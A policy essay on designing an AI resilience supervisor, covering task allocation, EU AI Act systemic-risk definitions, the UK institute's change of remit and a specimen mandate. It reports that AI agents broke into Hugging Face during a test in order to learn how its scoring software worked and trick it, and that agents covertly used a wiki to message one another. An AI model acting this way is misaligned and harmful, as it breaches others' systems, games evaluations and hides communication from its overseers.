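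The tool that Nagaraj and Lee's model favours most, a cap on any one model's share of banks' agents, is also the most awkward for an independent supervisor. If one foundation model ran 60% of banks' agents and the supervisor capped any model's share at 40%, a third of that developer's banking business would have to move to its rivals. Such a cap may be good prudential policy, but it is also industrial policy, with identifiable winners who would lobby for it. The supervisor could instead require each bank to have a tested substitute of its own choosing. That is fairer, but it does less about errors that different models share.

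Mehta adds two dangers. Heavy compliance costs could entrench the largest developers, since only they could afford them. The state could also use a coordinator with privileged knowledge of every laboratory to spy on capabilities or punish firms that had fallen out of favour. Mehta proposes strict limits on the use of reported data, along with judicial review and periodic reauthorisation by the legislature. With such limits, a supervisor of resilience could meet this condition, but one that set the pace of AI could not.

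### Oversight and esteem

Congress would struggle to oversee the agency today. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Baird calls Congress unprepared and wants a bipartisan commission first, like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. A commission could draft a standard, but it could not question officials every year. Legislators would also struggle to see some of the evidence, because publishing a newly discovered way to hijack agents would help attackers. Drill results are easier to publish, as bank stress test results are.

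The main danger for the esteem condition is that officials might care most about the approval of the laboratories they supervise. They would need skills that developers pay for, and some might hope for a job at a laboratory. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can join one, which would help but might make recruitment harder. The public would have little to judge officials by except failures, and a year without one could be luck. Published drills would give officials a record to defend, so the esteem condition, like the one on oversight, depends on how much of the work outsiders can see.

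### Which tasks could go to whom

Tucker's conditions give different answers for different tasks.

| Task | Best home | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running outage drills and publishing the results | Independent agency | Anyone can check them, and politicians may want to soften bad news |
| Judging whether a firm meets the resilience standard | Independent agency | The standard limits its discretion, and firms will lobby |
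| Investigating incidents | Independent agency | The findings may embarrass ministers as well as firms |
| Proposing the level of resilience | Ministers, with the legislature's approval | It weighs safety against cost |
| Capping dependence on one model, or naming systemically important developers | Agency under ministers | It moves business between named firms |
| Ordering a model offline in an emergency | Agency under ministers, with a judge's approval | It is urgent and drastic |
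| Pausing or slowing AI development | The legislature | It affects nearly everyone's interests |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities, monoculture indexes, forecasts of progress | Advisory body | The measures are uncertain or untried |

The emergency power is the hardest to assign. A failure among AI agents could spread within hours, and an independent official might act faster than a minister who feared for the stock market. But if the agency shut down a model that millions of people relied on, it would be deciding whose work stopped, as the Fed decided in 2008 which firms to save. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge for an order, which makes sense for a dangerous release but may be too slow for a spreading failure. A law could let the agency disconnect agents for a day on its own authority and require a minister's consent and a judge's order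 for anything longer.

Advisory work could later lead to binding requirements. If several years of drills showed that a monoculture index predicted which firms would fail together, the legislature could let the independent agency base its requirements on the index. If the index predicted nothing, an advisory body could drop it, and no firm would have lost customers because of it.

In the United States, even the independent tasks would be hard to protect from political pressure, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the heads of a new agency at will. Congress could assign the drills for banks to the Fed, whose governors still have job protection, but that would add another task outside monetary policy and would not cover hospitals.

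## How wide an AI supervisor's remit should be

A law that creates an AI supervisor has to define which failures the supervisor is responsible for. The European Union has adopted a broad definition that includes harm to society as a whole. A legislature could instead rank two or three objectives, as the UK Parliament did for the Financial Policy Committee, or limit the supervisor to failures that interrupt named services.

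A remit can be wide in the harms it covers or in the systems it applies to. The EU's rules cover almost every harm but apply to only some AI models. A supervisor of AI agents needs roughly the opposite, a remit that covers only some harms but applies to almost all systems.

### The EU's definition and its short list

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The impact may come from a model's wide use, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". That last phrase could cover almost any serious social problem. The Act's introduction, reproduced on the website AI Act Documents,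 gives examples including models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, and a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted, explains how developers can comply. A developer that signs it must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
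- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The four listed risks are a minimum, so the list narrows the definition less than it seems to. Developers must also consider the five kinds of harm named in the Act and identify any others that their models could cause. The Code's examples include discrimination, environmental damage, threats to economic security and harm to animal welfare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the duty as extending beyond the four.

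In practice the short list may matter more. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which already affect many people. They call the result a compromise and doubt that developers and the EU's AI Office will pay much attention to risks outside the four.

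The Code also lets each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two developers could therefore tolerate different levels of the same risk and both claim to comply. Under a resilience standard, the legislature would set one tolerance for all developers.

The EU unit responsible for enforcing all this had only 36 people when its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which matter for copyright.

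It is much easier to check whether a company has published a summary than whether it has kept a risk to society low. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on multiple tasks suggests that the unit will put more effort into the duty that is easier to check. There is no sign of this yet. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

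### Britain: from safety to security

A minister can change an AI body's remit much faster than the EU can change a law. On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

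MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the change as a broader role, because the institute took on ordinary crime as well as extreme dangers. The government presented it as a clearer focus. Both descriptions are fair, since the institute lost some subjects, including bias, and gained others. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, also said its work would not change, which suggests it had never done much on bias.

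None of this was mission creep, because the institute is part of a government department and the minister may direct it. But its remit can change whenever the minister's view does, and a new minister could restore bias to the list with another press release.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and gave the Fairness Innovation Challenge as an example. That programme supports developing ways to reduce bias. It may produce better software, but someone rejected for a job by a biased system cannot complain to it. If a supervisor's remit leaves out a harm, legislators should check that another body has the power to act on it.

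### Two other remits and six cases

A ranked remit, modelled on the Financial Policy Committee's, might give the supervisor the primary objective of keeping essential services running when AI systems fail. Subject to that, the supervisor would protect people from serious harm by AI systems. Subject to both, it would support the government's economic policy.

A narrow remit would cover only failures that spread between AI agents and interrupt named services, such as payments, emergency health care, electricity and telephones. The law would also set a tolerance for disruption, for example by requiring that each service be able to run for three days after losing any one AI model.

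The table applies the EU definition and these two invented remits to the same cases.

| Case | EU definition | Ranked remit | Narrow remit | Who could check success | Who else would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Partly | Yes, as serious harm | No | Investigators with access to the agents' records | Police and cybersecurity agencies |
| Discrimination at scale | Probably | Yes, as serious harm | No | Auditors who compare results between groups | Equality regulators and courts |
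| Mass false output | Doubtful | Arguable | No | Hardly anyone | Platform regulators and courts |
| Data-centre energy use | Probably | No | No | Anyone with the meter readings | Energy and planning authorities |
| Job losses | Arguable | Arguable | No | Statisticians, but not for AI's share | Legislatures and ministries |
| One model failing in many firms | Only for some models | Yes, as the primary objective | Yes, if the wording is right | Anyone who can read drill results | Financial regulators, for banks |

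The narrow remit leaves out five of the six cases. For four of them, this is a strength if the other bodies do their jobs. The break-in is a more serious omission.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved many more agents than the single rogue OpenAI agent described in early press coverage. Outside researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI was running the agents through a cybersecurity test at the time. In the records of the agents' reasoning, the most common motive for joining was to learn how the test's scoring software worked in order to trick it.

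Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into other companies' systems. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but said the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

The Code's short list covers both the cyberattack and the loss of control, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the main duties begin when a model goes on the market, and that OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the attack. One could reply that OpenAI signed the Code, which commits developers to assess risks throughout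 a model's life, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that took part, is now on the market. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted EU officials saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The Commission therefore got the information, but it is unclear whether it had a legal right to it.

The attack meets only half of the narrow remit's test, because a failure spread between agents but did not interrupt payments, hospitals or any other named service. A supervisor with that remit would have had no authority over the most alarming AI incident of the year. Yet agents that could break into Hugging Face might have broken into a bank or a hospital instead. A narrow remit therefore needs to include the power to investigate such near misses, even if the supervisor cannot set rules about them.

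A supervisor that waited for developers to report would also learn of such attacks late. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI dated the start of the main attack to 8 July and found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July. If the deadline applied, it would have fallen on 25 July, 17 days after the main attack began. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test.

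In another case that year, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers noticed this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so no deadline in the Code clearly applied.

A year without reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that a supervisor was succeeding. Outsiders could study the July attack in detail only because OpenAI gave two research organisations about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. A supervisor with its own right of access could have chosen the dates.

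### Three harms under EU law

Hacker and colleagues tested the EU's rules on discrimination, false output and damage to the environment. They compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, and with a framework of their own. Their framework treats a harm as systemic if it is large in scale, hurts society beyond the sum of individual injuries, is hard to reverse, and spreads in ways that are hard to predict.

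According to the paper's abstract, the present definitions exclude discrimination and mass false output. In its case studies, however, discrimination and environmental damage fit the AI Act, while false output may not, because the Act requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that a risk qualifies only if advanced models make it significantly worse than older ones do.

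This can produce odd results. Suppose older models create a 10% yearly chance of some disaster and the newest models raise it to 10.5%. That risk would probably not qualify, because it barely depends on advanced capabilities. If older models create a 1% yearly chance of another disaster and the newest raise it to 4%, that risk would qualify, although it is less than half as large.

On discrimination, the evidence that more advanced models are more biased is mixed. Hacker and colleagues rely instead on the fact that more people use and trust these models. Shared use can turn an ordinary bias into a wider problem, for the same reason that fraud checks built on one model fail together. If five employers screen applicants with the same model and it wrongly rejects a suitable applicant, that person may miss out on all five jobs.

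That is a good reason for somebody to audit hiring software, and auditors could check whether the results improve. But courts and equality regulators can already act on unlawful discrimination. The AI Act's rules for software used in hiring and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, and national authorities will enforce most of them. A general AI supervisor would duplicate much of this work.

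False output is harder to fit into the Act because newer models tend to make mistakes less often. But the total number of false answers can still rise if the newer models are used more. If an older model gives 10 million answers a day and 5% are wrong, it produces 500,000 false answers, while a successor that gives 100 million with 2% wrong produces 2 million. Hacker and colleagues add that a better model's mistakes may be more convincing. They see a "narrow road" to covering false output under the Act. The Digital Services Act can cover it when a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU builds AI into its service.

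To judge its success at reducing misinformation, an AI supervisor would have to estimate how much of what people read is false, and so decide what is true on disputed subjects. Officials whom voters cannot remove are poorly suited to making those decisions. Courts can rule on a particular false statement that harms a specific person, after hearing both sides.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the most advanced models need far more computing power, and so more electricity and water. Energy use is the easiest of the three to measure, but that is not enough reason to give it to an AI supervisor. The EU's emissions permits would also blunt the supervisor's efforts, because power stations that supplied less electricity to data centres could sell their spare permits. Local shortages of water or grid capacity are a separate problem, which planning and energy authorities can measure for factories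 and data centres alike.

All three harms count as systemic under Hacker and colleagues' own framework. It excludes some cases, such as a chatbot's false claim that one Norwegian man was involved in a child's murder, but it gives no figure for how much harm is enough. It would therefore be more useful for choosing what to study than for limiting an agency's power. To help with this problem, they suggest defining systemic risk broadly but listing separately which models have to meet the strictest duties. A legislature could likewise let a supervisor study a broad subject but give it narrow powers.

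### Lost jobs and a shared model

Job losses fit the EU definition about as well as energy use does, since the Code mentions economic security and mass redundancies would affect society as a whole. Statisticians would notice the redundancies within months, but could not easily tell how many of them AI had caused. If employment in an industry fell by 5% during a recession, a supervisor and its critics could disagree about whether the recession or the supervisor was to blame.

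The ranked remit would make this worse. Losing a job is a serious harm, so officials could try to slow the spread of AI agents. They would also have to support the government's economic policy, which might be to spread agents quickly. The ranking would put preventing harm first, but officials would still have to decide whether redundancy counted as harm. Legislatures can tax, retrain and compensate people, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly.

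The clearest case for a supervisor is the failure of one model that many firms use, because no regulator oversees banks, hospitals and telephone companies together. The EU definition handles this case badly. The Act's main test is the amount of computation used to train the model, although the Commission can consider other factors. If thousands of firms rely on an older model, the danger comes from their dependence on it, not from advanced capability. A model can also lose its systemic status when newer ones overtake it, even if just as many firms still use it. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem".

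Read literally, a narrow mandate limited to failures that spread between agents would not cover shared failures. If a model goes offline, for example, every agent that runs on it stops at the same moment, but nothing has spread from one agent to another. Legislators would have to mention shared failures as well.

### Which kind of width helps

One argument for a wide remit is that nobody can list the dangers of a new technology in advance. The European Commission describes its thinking about AI agents as "only preliminary". A financial committee limited to recognised dangers would have missed the mortgage bundles that failed in 2007, and an AI supervisor limited to a short list of dangers could make a similar mistake.

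This is a serious argument, but the July attack gives it only limited support. The Code had listed cyberattacks and loss of control a year before. The gap was that the Act's duties may not have applied to an unreleased model, and adding harms to the list would not have closed it. Legislators could close it by letting the supervisor examine any model or agent, new or old, released or not, whose failure could interrupt a named service.

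The other argument is that regulators leave gaps between them. *Collective societal risks* (2026), by Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, warns that some harms from AI build up through repetition and scale and do not fit existing legal categories. Each exposure may be trivial or legal, so no regulator has a case to bring.

Reed and colleagues describe a similar gap in the supply chain, where no one sees the whole system. The company that trains a model knows many of its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the bank that uses it may never hear about those weaknesses. Other companies adapt the model in between, often without telling anyone what they changed.

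These gaps are a reason to give a supervisor wide access to information, including from companies that do not serve the public directly, but a weaker reason to give it power over every harm it discovers. Four provisions could deal with most of the remaining gaps.

The supervisor could have a duty to refer problems outside its remit to other regulators. If its inspectors found that a hospital's scheduling agent put one ethnic group at the back of the queue, they would send the evidence to the equality regulator, which would have to publish a reply within 60 days. If no regulator had the power to act, the matter would go to the legislature. Regulators could send empty replies, but legislators could count them because they would be published. If the supervisor made 12 referrals in a year and nine received the reply "no power to act", legislators would know that the law had a gap.

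The supervisor could also advise ministers on dangers outside its remit. Advice, like a central banker's speech, is not mission creep, but a company may treat it as an order when it comes from the body that inspects the company every year. The supervisor should therefore advise only ministers, publish its advice, and limit it to dangers it finds in its own work.

Legislators should review the list of services and the tolerance on a fixed schedule. The House of Lords committee wanted a review of the Bank of England's remit every five years, which is probably too slow for AI. A review every three years would still give the supervisor time to build a record. The old list should stay in force until legislators agree on a new one. If it lapsed automatically, companies that disliked the rules could get rid of them by delaying the vote.

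If agents began to disrupt a service that was not on the list, such as food distribution, a minister could publish an emergency order adding it for 90 days. The order would expire unless the legislature renewed it, because a government may be slow to give up a useful power, as happened with the wartime cap on American bond yields.

These provisions would let the supervisor examine nearly anything but act on very little. The ranked remit could achieve some of the same results, but its second objective, preventing serious harm, would bring back most of the EU's list. Ranking the objectives would not help much, because the supervisor could pass all its drills and then spend its remaining time on whichever harms its officials cared about most.

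### A specimen mandate

The following text is an illustration. No legislature has proposed it.

1. **Objective.** The supervisor shall ensure that payments, emergency health care, electricity and telephone services can each run for three days when AI agents fail, whether the failure spreads between agents or strikes many at once through a shared model or supplier.
2. **Reach.** The supervisor may inspect any AI model or agent, released or not, that could cause such a failure.
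3. **Near misses.** The supervisor may investigate any case in which agents enter another organisation's systems without permission, and shall publish its findings. This power does not allow it to make rules on other subjects.
4. **Referral.** The supervisor shall send evidence of other harms to the responsible regulator, which shall reply in public within 60 days. If no regulator is responsible, the supervisor shall inform the legislature.
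5. **Advice.** The supervisor may publish advice to ministers on dangers that its work has revealed.
6. **Review.** The legislature shall vote on the list of services and the three-day standard every three years. Both remain in force until it changes them.
7. **Emergencies.** A minister may add a service for 90 days by published order. Only the legislature may extend the order.

The supervisor could test the objective with drills, although a one-day drill would cover only part of a three-day standard. Ministers and legislators would decide which services matter and how long they must last, and the supervisor would decide whether each company had done enough.

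The weakest point of the objective is the word "run", because a service can keep running and be wrong. Suppose hospitals use one model to read scans, and 10,000 scans a year show a tumour. After an update, the model misses 3% of the tumours instead of 1%, so 200 more patients a year go home without a diagnosis. The supervisor has still met its objective, because no hospital closes and every drill succeeds. This is the kind of error that agents on a shared model are most likely to make together.

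Legislators could add a standard of accuracy for each service. The supervisor would then need separate groups of experts to judge the accuracy of scans, payment checks and emergency calls. Under the specimen, if it found the missed tumours at all, it could only refer them to the health regulator and wait up to 60 days for a reply.
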